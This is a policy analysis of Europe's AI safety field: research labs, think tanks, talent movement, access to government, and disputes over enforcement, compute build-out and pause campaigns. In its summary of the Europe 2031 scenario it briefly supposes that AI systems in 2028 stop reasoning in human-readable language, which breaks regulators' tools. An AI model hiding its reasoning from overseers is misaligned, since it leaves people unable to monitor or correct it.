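Technical AI safety is now well established at several continental universities and institutes. In Tübingen, Maksym Andriushchenko leads a group on AI safety and alignment at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where colleagues study the security of language models and AI agents. Florian Tramèr's laboratory at ETH Zurich studies how to attack machine-learning systems and steal data from them, and how to defend them. Both men studied at EPFL in Lausanne, where Andriushchenko took his doctorate and Tramèr his first degrees. Matthias Samwald in Vienna and Jan Kulveit in Prague also lead research groups.

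These university laboratories can take doctoral students, which think tanks cannot. It is hard to count the places they offer in AI safety, because the students enrol in computer science or a similar subject. A thesis on making image classifiers robust could count as AI safety at one university and as ordinary machine learning at another. Most of the laboratories do little lobbying. The clearest exception is Samwald, who chaired a working group for the EU's Code of Practice.

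Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley are stronger than continental universities in work that combines technology and policy, where the continental think tanks need allies. Oxford has the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Cambridge has two centres that study the long-term effects of AI. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded in 2016, has several professors and many former doctoral students. A minister who wants an independent professor to explain what a dangerous model might do, and how the law could respond, will find more candidates at these three universities than in Paris, Berlin and Brussels combined.

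Britain and the United States owe much of their lead to private donors. Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley about $5.5 million to start Stuart Russell's centre, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also relied heavily on philanthropy. Continental universities depend more on state funding and have less experience building a centre around one donor's interest. New subjects therefore take longer to establish there, but they are also harder to lose, because a professor with a permanent post keeps working on the subject after a donor withdraws.

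University rules can also slow a group down. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, four years before the institute closed. GovAI, which began at Oxford as part of the same community, became a separate organisation and moved its British office to London in April 2025. In the following months it hired staff and opened a programme in Washington, both of which would have taken much longer under a faculty's rules. CeSIA's distance from the universities makes it easier to respond to a new model within weeks, as it wants to do.

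CeSIA still has some academic ties. It teaches the accredited courses at the ENS and Paris-Saclay, and its scientific director, Vincent Corruble, is an associate professor at Sorbonne University who regularly visits Russell's centre in Berkeley. But an accredited course is less secure than a professorship. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie taught the seminar while running a non-profit funded by donations, and if those stopped, the universities would have to find another teacher or drop the subject.

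The hubs' biggest advantage in training now comes from programmes outside the degree system. GovAI's fellowships give people three months to do a supervised research project and meet others in the field. The programme received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 a year earlier. GovAI's director puts the number of participants that year at 74, and its chapter on training gives 81, so roughly one application in 230 succeeded, compared with about one in seven for the ML4Good bootcamps. Fellows also have much longer than the bootcamps' eight days to produce something an employer can read, and they do it in the cities where many of the employers are.

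### Who leaves and who comes back

There seems to be no reliable count of how many Europeans leave for the anglophone hubs or later return. GovAI, which comes closest to having the data, has built a database of its fellows' careers and reports that about 60 percent have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. But its report doesn't break the figure down by nationality or by the country where fellows work. Adding those two details would show how many French or German fellows went home.

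The alumni employers GovAI names in its annual report include Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Senate, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and several British and American think tanks, but no EU institution or continental safety group. The list is not a fair sample, because GovAI is likely to name the employers that would most impress donors. But if many alumni worked in the Commission's AI Office, GovAI would presumably have said so.

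The French data are just as limited. In its Manifund appeal, CeSIA said its team had reached more than 1,000 students in two years and directed more than 30 of them towards careers in AI safety, but it did not say how many of those stayed in France.

Some people have moved from continental Europe to British or American organisations, and others have moved back. Fabien Roger, a French researcher who advised CeSIA when it launched, works for Anthropic, and Markus Anderljung, a Swede, directs policy and research at GovAI. Kulveit returned from Oxford to Prague, and Tramèr returned to Switzerland after a doctorate at Stanford. Alexandre Variengien interned at Redwood Research in Berkeley and wrote his master's thesis at Conjecture, a London start-up, before co-founding CeSIA.

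Some emigration benefits the continental groups, because those who return bring skills they could hardly have learned in Paris or Prague at the time. The groups lose more when experienced people stay abroad. CeSIA said in 2024 that it was hard to find anyone who both knew the subject deeply and had good connections among French policymakers. A person who spends ten years in London may become excellent at AI governance without getting to know anyone at the French economy ministry.

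Visas are one practical barrier. Since Brexit, German and French citizens have generally needed one to take a job in London, and GovAI lists visas among its staff costs. Pay probably matters more. CeSIA's first budget allowed about $35,000 per full-time post, and a young engineer could earn several times that at an AI company.

CeSIA no longer requires all its staff to live in France or speak French. In its May 2026 advertisement, it offered work from Paris or anywhere in the EU or Britain, and did not require French for its head of policy analysis. This lets it compete for people who have already settled in London. The change may also weaken CeSIA's main asset, since a head of policy analysis who can't read a French bill or follow a debate in the Assemblée nationale will depend on colleagues for that information.

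### Who gets into government

In Britain, people from the AI safety community work in government as well as advising it. Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI and then led a governance team at OpenAI, is chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

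No continental group has anyone in a comparable position. The nearest equivalents are temporary or advisory roles, such as Daniel Privitera's in drafting the Code of Practice and Nicolas Moës's on the EU's Scientific Panel. The AI Office's safety unit has a little over 40 staff, less than half as many as the British institute's technical team. France's INESIA cannot hire anyone in its own name.

GovAI also lends staff to public bodies. In 2025 it placed people in Britain's technology department and at the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, and Anderljung once worked in the Cabinet Office on the same basis. A department short of expertise gets someone in-house who can explain a model evaluation, and GovAI gets a colleague who knows which papers ministers read. One objection is that this gives an organisation with its own views on regulation a place inside a department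 that makes the rules.

The easy movement between British think tanks, government and companies has a similar drawback. Nitarshan Rajkumar worked for Britain's safety institute and then helped to write the EU's Code as a vice-chair. By November 2025 he was working on international policy at Anthropic, which had signed the Code. There is no sign that he did anything improper. But a rights group that took part in the drafting through muted online meetings could reasonably wonder whether the people writing the Code would soon be working for AI companies.

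Continental groups get meetings with officials more often than jobs. LobbyFacts lists seven high-level Commission meetings for The Future Society up to September 2024, although two entries with the same date, subject and official appear to be a single call. Three of the calls were in autumn 2023, when the rules on general-purpose models were changing. One, with a member of commissioner Thierry Breton's staff, was on 23 November, three days after the Commission helped put forward a text with a computing threshold. Another was on 30 November, about a week before the final talks began.

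That is better evidence of access than most continental groups can offer, but it does not show influence. The list gives the subject of the November calls only as "AI Act" or its equivalent. It also leaves out meetings with lower-level officials, who often know more about the text and have more time for a think tank.

CeSIA has become good at bringing officials together. According to Segerie's CV, its red lines workshop in New Delhi included officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO. CeSIA has also reached AI companies' safety teams, but in London and with a much richer American partner. In March 2026 it helped FAR.AI run a workshop there where Anthropic, DeepMind and other developers compared their risk thresholds.

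In November 2025, GovAI held an event at its own office on the two years since the Bletchley summit. The speakers included Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, along with Leung and Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to the Prime Minister on AI. KIRA sent its study of data centres to the Chancellery, five ministries and members of the Bundestag, but the register entry recording this does not show whether anyone read it.

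### Lawmakers' signatures

ControlAI has probably reached more legislators than any continental safety group. More than 110 British parliamentarians back its campaign. That is fewer than one in ten members of the two houses, but it is a lot for a cause that hardly any of them had heard of a few years ago. ControlAI's German page listed only one supporter from the Bundestag.

The German campaign began only in 2026, so it is too early to conclude that German politicians are harder to persuade. Members of the House of Lords also face no elections and often have no party post to lose, so they risk little by signing an alarming statement. The Bundestag has no unelected members. A fairer test would compare only elected members of both parliaments after the same number of meetings.

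The British signatures also have limits, since a parliamentarian who thinks superintelligence is dangerous may still vote with the government on every AI bill. In the EU, a single rapporteur's adviser can have more influence on a clause than a hundred sympathetic members who don't sit on the right committee. ControlAI's method works well for putting a subject on the agenda but less well for settling the kind of detail the continental groups try to influence, such as whether a developer must report an incident within two days or 15.

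ControlAI also has closer ties to the continental groups than its separate campaign suggests. When CeSIA launched, one of its five board members, Adam Shimi, worked for ControlAI. Three others came from groups in Lausanne and Geneva and from the European Network for AI Safety, and the fifth worked for LightOn, a French AI company. Members of such a board pass ideas between their organisations, which makes it hard to tell whether a campaign began in London or Paris.

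### A binding law that others can use too

Neither Britain nor the United States has a national law like the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. A British group that wants a developer to change its practice has to persuade the developer, or persuade Parliament to pass a law. In Brussels, a group can ask the AI Office to enforce an existing duty. The difference is greatest when a company refuses to cooperate, because Britain's AI Security Institute depends on the company's consent and the Commission does not.

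American groups have no federal law to work with, but they do have binding state laws, including in California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters. GovAI expects much of its risk management team's work in 2026 to be about how companies can comply with new legal requirements, such as those in California, New York and the EU.

Experts from the hubs also work on the EU's law, and they have more money and time than the continental groups. Anderljung helped to write the Code of Practice, and other GovAI staff gave the Commission's research centre expert opinions on the Act's scope. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the chair of the Act's Scientific Panel, is a research professor at Cambridge and sits on GovAI's board. The Future of Life Institute spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, about 3 percent of its expenses. It could double that amount without much difficulty, while an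 extra €446,619 would more than triple KIRA's income.

The critics can fairly say that the hubs are well represented even in the institutions where continental groups should have the advantage. But Ó hÉigeartaigh is Irish and Anderljung is Swedish, so the EU is getting help from Europeans who built their careers in Britain when few continental employers would have paid them to do this work.

Continental groups keep an advantage in the national capitals, where officials may prefer to discuss a draft in German or French with someone who will still be there after the vote. They also have better access to Commission jobs, which normally go only to EU citizens. A French graduate of an ML4Good camp can apply for a job helping to enforce the AI Act that is closed to most of GovAI's British and American fellows.

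## Where the groups disagree about strategy

Nearly all the continental groups think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about what Europe should do to prevent one. Some want the EU to enforce its AI law and make it stricter. Others want Europe to build enough computing power and industry that the US government and the AI companies have to listen to it. PauseAI, Pause IA and the London group ControlAI want governments to stop the most dangerous AI development.

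Many organisations combine these aims. CeSIA campaigns for both enforcement and red lines, and the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends special zones for data centres alongside stronger global governance. But a group with few staff and little time with ministers has to decide what to ask for first.

### Enforce the law and make it stricter

CeSIA compares AI models with airliners to argue for enforcement. The EU's aviation safety agency has a 1,389-page standard for aircraft weighing more than 5,700 kg. In its July 2026 newsletter, CeSIA explains that any fault capable of destroying the aircraft must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, which is less than one such failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The agency checks the manufacturer's evidence, and its own pilots take part in the test flights.

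AI developers assess their own models against limits they set themselves. If a model exceeds a limit, the company can fix the model or argue for a higher limit, and the AI Act sets no numerical limit of its own. CeSIA also argues that aviation grew because of its safety standards, and that the EU is hardly sovereign if it doesn't enforce its own laws.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect because engineers understand aircraft parts and have decades of accident records, so they can estimate how often a part will fail. Nobody can calculate the odds that a new model will help somebody build a weapon, so the EU could not copy aviation's one-in-a-billion rule directly. It could still copy the outside inspection, which does not require such a number. Signatories of the Code of Practice are already expected to obtain independent evaluations, with wide exceptions. Making these evaluations compulsory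 would mean amending the Act, and the Digital Omnibus showed that reopening a law also gives industry a chance to push for its own changes.

### Build computing power: the Europe 2031 scenario

The best-known case for building up European capacity is Europe 2031, which appeared on 11 June 2026. It is a story of nearly 20,000 words about two friends, one a Commission official whose superiors won't take AI seriously and the other the founder of a company in Silicon Valley. Several of its authors work for safety organisations, among them Philip Fox of KIRA, Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos of Arq, and Lily Stelling of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Others are the investor Judith Dada and Michiel Bakker, an MIT professor who also works at Google DeepMind. Europe 2031 states that the authors took part in a personal capacity and received no money from the AI industry for the project.

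The scenario's ideas were not new. The American research organisation RAND had already advised the Commission to aim for "strategic indispensability" instead of sovereignty over every part of AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones* had proposed zones to close the gap in AI infrastructure. Maximilian Negele, who co-wrote the scenario and used to lead RAND's work on European frontier AI, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, that he and his colleagues had written papers and briefed policymakers, but "somehow nothing stuck", so they tried fiction.

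The story starts from the fact that Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 80 percent. Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) describes what follows from this:

- In 2027, Germany and France propose that critical public services use only European AI. Criminals then get hold of a freely downloadable model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, and organisations that had already switched to weaker European systems end up paying ransoms.
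- In 2028, AI systems stop reasoning in language that people can read, which breaks the tools regulators rely on. Washington forces the Netherlands to restrict exports by ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the makers of advanced chips depend on.
- In 2029, computing power runs short. The United States rations it by country and halves the amount most of Europe gets from American cloud companies.
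- In 2030, foreign firms with better AI outcompete European ones and buy their factories.
- In 2031, Washington demands control of ASML, the only asset Europe has left to bargain with.

The paper makes five proposals. Europe should invest in data centres, chips and energy on a scale it has never attempted in peacetime. It should form a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which could also mediate between Washington and Beijing. It should let firms adopt AI faster while retraining and supporting the workers they displace, as Denmark does. It should build on its strengths in robotics and industrial AI. Politicians should offer voters an attractive picture of what AI can do.

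The most disputed detail, in the first proposal, is that American companies could build data centres on European soil in return for guaranteeing Europe access to the best models. The authors think Europe can't build enough by itself.

The story hardly mentions loss of control. But on the project's website, the authors say there is "a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong", and that in the worst cases this could lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They also strongly support the Code of Practice. They say little about loss of control in the story because, they explain, Europe needs power before it can do anything about the risks. Negele gave the more practical reason that the story worked better with a single theme.

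*Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that two days after the scenario's publication, the US government told Anthropic to block foreigners from its latest Fable model. In the scenario, such a move comes only in 2029 and is caused by a shortage of chips. Negele thinks the actual order came partly from a quarrel between the government and Anthropic, and partly from fears that users could get around the model's safeguards. The order is therefore good evidence that Washington can cut Europe off, but it does not show that more data centres would stop it from doing so.

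KIRA's study of German data centres makes a similar argument in milder terms. Even its least ambitious strategy needs 850,000 chips, and Fox and colleagues propose a "sovereign" minimum of 200,000. They count a data centre as sovereign only if it is in the EU and a European organisation runs it, though its chips may come from anywhere. They think only sovereign centres protect a country from foreign governments that cut off computing power or attach conditions to it.

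The American data centres that Europe 2031 would welcome are not sovereign by that definition, although Fox co-wrote both documents. The two can be reconciled, because KIRA's study also describes benefits of data centres on German soil that don't depend on who runs them, such as shorter delays for industrial robots. But foreign companies could own most of the capacity in even the study's cheapest strategy, and that capacity would then not give Germany the protection that the study attributes to sovereign centres.

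### Slow down or stop

The best argument for a halt is that the other two strategies assume someone can make the next generation of models safe, or at least notice in time that it isn't. If nobody can, inspections would confirm the danger without removing it, and using European data centres would only move it. A pause would give researchers time to catch up. PauseAI and Pause IA want it to cover all more powerful general systems, whereas ControlAI's ban on superintelligence would not affect today's chatbots.

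The leading developers are in the United States and China, so a halt within Europe would change little, and the European campaigners have to persuade their governments to press for a treaty. They can draw on two recent documents mentioned in CeSIA's July newsletter. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an agreement between Washington and Beijing that delays superhuman AI by ten years. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario that inspired Europe 2031. The other document is a "model treaty" from the Future of Life Institute, for which CeSIA helped to work out the prohibitions.

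Longterm Wiki lists no policy wins for PauseAI so far. This is unsurprising for such a young movement, but it means there are no successes by which to judge its methods.

### What the French survey can show

Campaigners for a slowdown can cite OpinionWay's 2026 survey for CeSIA, in which 42 percent of respondents wanted to slow AI development sharply or pause it temporarily. Only 8 percent wanted to accelerate it in France and Europe. 62 percent chose "safety, rights and ethics" as the top priority for AI, while 21 percent chose "performance and innovation". Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities of AI that threaten human life or fundamental rights.

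CeSIA's newsletter about the survey omits the sample size and the full questions. If OpinionWay interviewed about 1,000 people, as is common in national polls, the sampling error would be about three percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between 8% and 42%.

The wording matters more, because someone who wants to slow AI sharply may still oppose a pause, so the 42 percent doesn't measure how many people agree with Pause IA. Half the respondents wanted neither acceleration nor a sharp slowdown. The choice between "safety, rights and ethics" and "performance and innovation" sets three appealing terms against two, and respondents didn't have to give anything up to choose either.

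Whoever commissions a poll has a say in the questions and can decide which results to publish, but the poll can still show the general direction of opinion. The cross-party support for CeSIA's measures is also useful for a politician to know. If OpinionWay repeated the same questions every year, the trend would be informative even if the wording were slanted.

A poll like this is weak evidence of what people would accept when a measure has drawbacks for them. The most useful question for settling the groups' dispute would be whether France should slow down even if the United States and China do not. Supporters of Europe 2031 would expect many of the 42 percent to change their minds if asked this. CeSIA reports no such question, though it would be easy to add.

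### Does computing power give leverage over safety?

Juijn thinks the EU will struggle to enforce even the existing AI Act without more computing power. The Act relies on American companies wanting to keep their European customers. But if computing power becomes scarce, he told Science|Business, they will have little reason to keep serving Europe, because they can sell everything they have elsewhere (*Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*). On this view, CeSIA's strategy depends on Europe building more computing power.

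He told Schaefer that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American data centres on European soil. The threat is real but awkward to use, because the same data centres would be running models for European hospitals and factories. Cutting the power would deprive the American owner of income, but it might also leave Europeans without a service they couldn't replace.

The most thorough critic is Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, she calculates that the scenario's target of giving Europe 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2031 would take about 55 gigawatts, compared with roughly 2 today. Running continuously, the data centres would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than all of Germany used in 2024. In return, Europe would get promises of access. Kaltheuner doubts these would hold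 when needed, because in the scenario itself Washington cuts Europe's share as soon as supplies run short.

She also questions whether access to the best models is worth so much. Abilities that first appear in the leading models have appeared in others within three or four months on average. If this continues, Europe could use slightly older models that anyone can download. Negele answers that a country would still need computing power to run them. That is true, but the country would need far less from Washington.

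The events of 2026 somewhat support the critics. Britain's AI institute probably had a part in the release of Mythos more because of its testing expertise and good relations than because of British data centres. This suggests that governments have a cheaper way to get access than building data centres, at least if they want to test a model rather than use it throughout their economy.

The scenario also has a timing problem. It predicts that regulators' tools will stop working in 2028, but Europe would not reach its 15 percent until 2031. That leverage would come three years too late to make those models safer.

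Two future events would help settle the matter. The next time the US government restricts a model, researchers could compare countries that host a lot of American computing power, such as the United Arab Emirates, with similar partners that don't. And if the AI Office orders an American company to change a model and the company withdraws it from Europe instead, that would support Juijn's view that a market alone is not enough.

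### Does a European build-out speed up the race?

Sarah Weiler, a doctoral researcher at Strathclyde who studies foreign policy, worries that more data centres could make AI improve too fast for safety researchers to keep up. Weiler's *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the scenario accepts a race as inevitable instead of asking how to stop it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute also told Schaefer that Europe should not copy the American model of giant cloud companies and highly autonomous systems, because of the consequences for safety.

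According to ARY News' *Europe’s viral doomsday scenario explained*, Petropoulos replies that the world can build only a limited number of data centres each year, regardless of demand, so the question is how many should be in the United States. If he is right, a data centre in Spain replaces one in Virginia and doesn't speed up the AI race.

That depends on what limits construction. If chip factories can't produce any more, Petropoulos is right. If developers have chips but lack electricity or building permits, European sites with fast permits would add to the world's total. According to CeSIA's July newsletter, local opposition in the United States blocked or delayed almost $130 billion of data centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. Some of the chips meant for those projects may have gone to other American sites, but the figure suggests that chips are not the only limit, and that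 Europe's offer of land and power could speed up construction a little.

A European data centre build-out adds computing capacity if chips are sitting in warehouses for lack of power. If finished data centres are short of chips instead, the build-out mostly moves capacity from one place to another. Company records could show which is the case better than argument can.

Europe 2031 mainly calls for data centres to run existing models, which is less worrying than training more powerful ones. But these data centres can still support training indirectly, because an American company that serves its European customers from Spain frees up chips at home that it can use for training.

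### Does it help those who want weaker rules?

Weiler's political objection is that a campaign for data centres will strengthen people who want less regulation of every kind. Companies that build them will ask for looser environmental and labour standards, and may then present AI rules as another obstacle to European prosperity. One commenter on the post complained more bluntly that the scenario proposed nothing that Silicon Valley's opponents of regulation would dislike.

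That is unfair to the paper, which calls for faster permits and more flexible labour markets but explicitly supports the Code of Practice. Quick planning permission for a building is also compatible with strict tests for the AI models run there. But a politician can quote the paper's alarming story and ignore a paragraph in its questions and answers. The centre-right parties that would support faster permits also wanted industrial products taken out of the AI Act.

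So far there is more evidence that the scenario changed discussions than that it weakened any rule. Kaltheuner writes that within weeks, people in closed meetings had gone from asking how Europe could become sovereign to wanting access to the best models at any cost. As a critic of the scenario, she has no reason to exaggerate its influence, but she may still overrate it. The scenario cannot have caused the Commission to propose the Omnibus or the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission proposed the Omnibus seven months before the scenario appeared, and the Act came out a week before it.

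European leaders have since adopted Europe 2031's diagnosis but not its main remedy. At a summit in Paris in early December 2026, von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and Macron said of AI that "we want to win this race". Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity together, and that BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will set up chip design centres. All of these companies are European, whereas Europe 2031 called for deals with the American ones.

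Seven governments also launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory for research beyond today's language models. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it starts with more than €1 billion, and the participating countries plan to contribute 100 million hours of chip time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or less than 6 percent of the sovereign minimum KIRA wants for Germany alone. A laboratory of that size will not alarm the US government or accelerate the AI race much. It could do valuable safety research if its founders wanted it to, and safety groups could usefully ask for a fixed share of the chip time.

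The dispute about weaker rules will be easier to judge once Parliament and the Council amend the Cloud and AI Development Act. Weiler's worry will prove justified if the lawmakers who quote Europe 2031 also try to loosen the rules on general-purpose models. If they keep permits and model safety separate, that would support Europe 2031's choice of allies.

### Can insiders and campaigners help each other?

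A minister who has just heard PauseAI Germany demand a worldwide halt may find KIRA's request for a testing institute modest by comparison. Campaigners can also say things publicly that insiders can't say without risking their access to officials. In return, insiders can tell campaigners which decision is coming up and who will make it. These exchanges are easy because the field is small. Charles Martinet of CeSIA, for example, helped with Europe 2031, although CeSIA mostly works on rules.

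A minister may put everyone who talks about AI catastrophe in the same category and stop listening to all of them. This risk is greater when the groups want opposite things. If KIRA asks for 850,000 chips and PauseAI wants to stop large training runs, an official who would rather do nothing can say that even the safety experts disagree.

Officials can also accept the easiest part of each request. Macron signed voluntary safety commitments in November and promised to win the race three weeks later. The office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, had published the September call for more control of advanced models, and he also attended the December summit. Neither president had accepted a binding limit on what companies may build, and they seem to have felt no contradiction.

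The Paris Call is the closest example of a test of cooperation between insiders and critics. SaferAI signed it, while CeSIA complained that it was too weak. This could be a sensible division of labour, with one group keeping its access to policymakers and the other asking for more. Nothing published so far shows that CeSIA's criticism improved the text, or that SaferAI used that criticism to press for stronger wording.

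ControlAI could run an experiment in Berlin. It has to approach members of the Bundestag one after another, so it could draw lots to decide whom to contact first. After six months, KIRA could invite the members ControlAI had briefed and those still waiting to a meeting about the German institute. If the briefed members were more likely to attend, the campaign would be helping the insiders get access. If they were less likely to attend, KIRA would have good reason to ask ControlAI to change its message.
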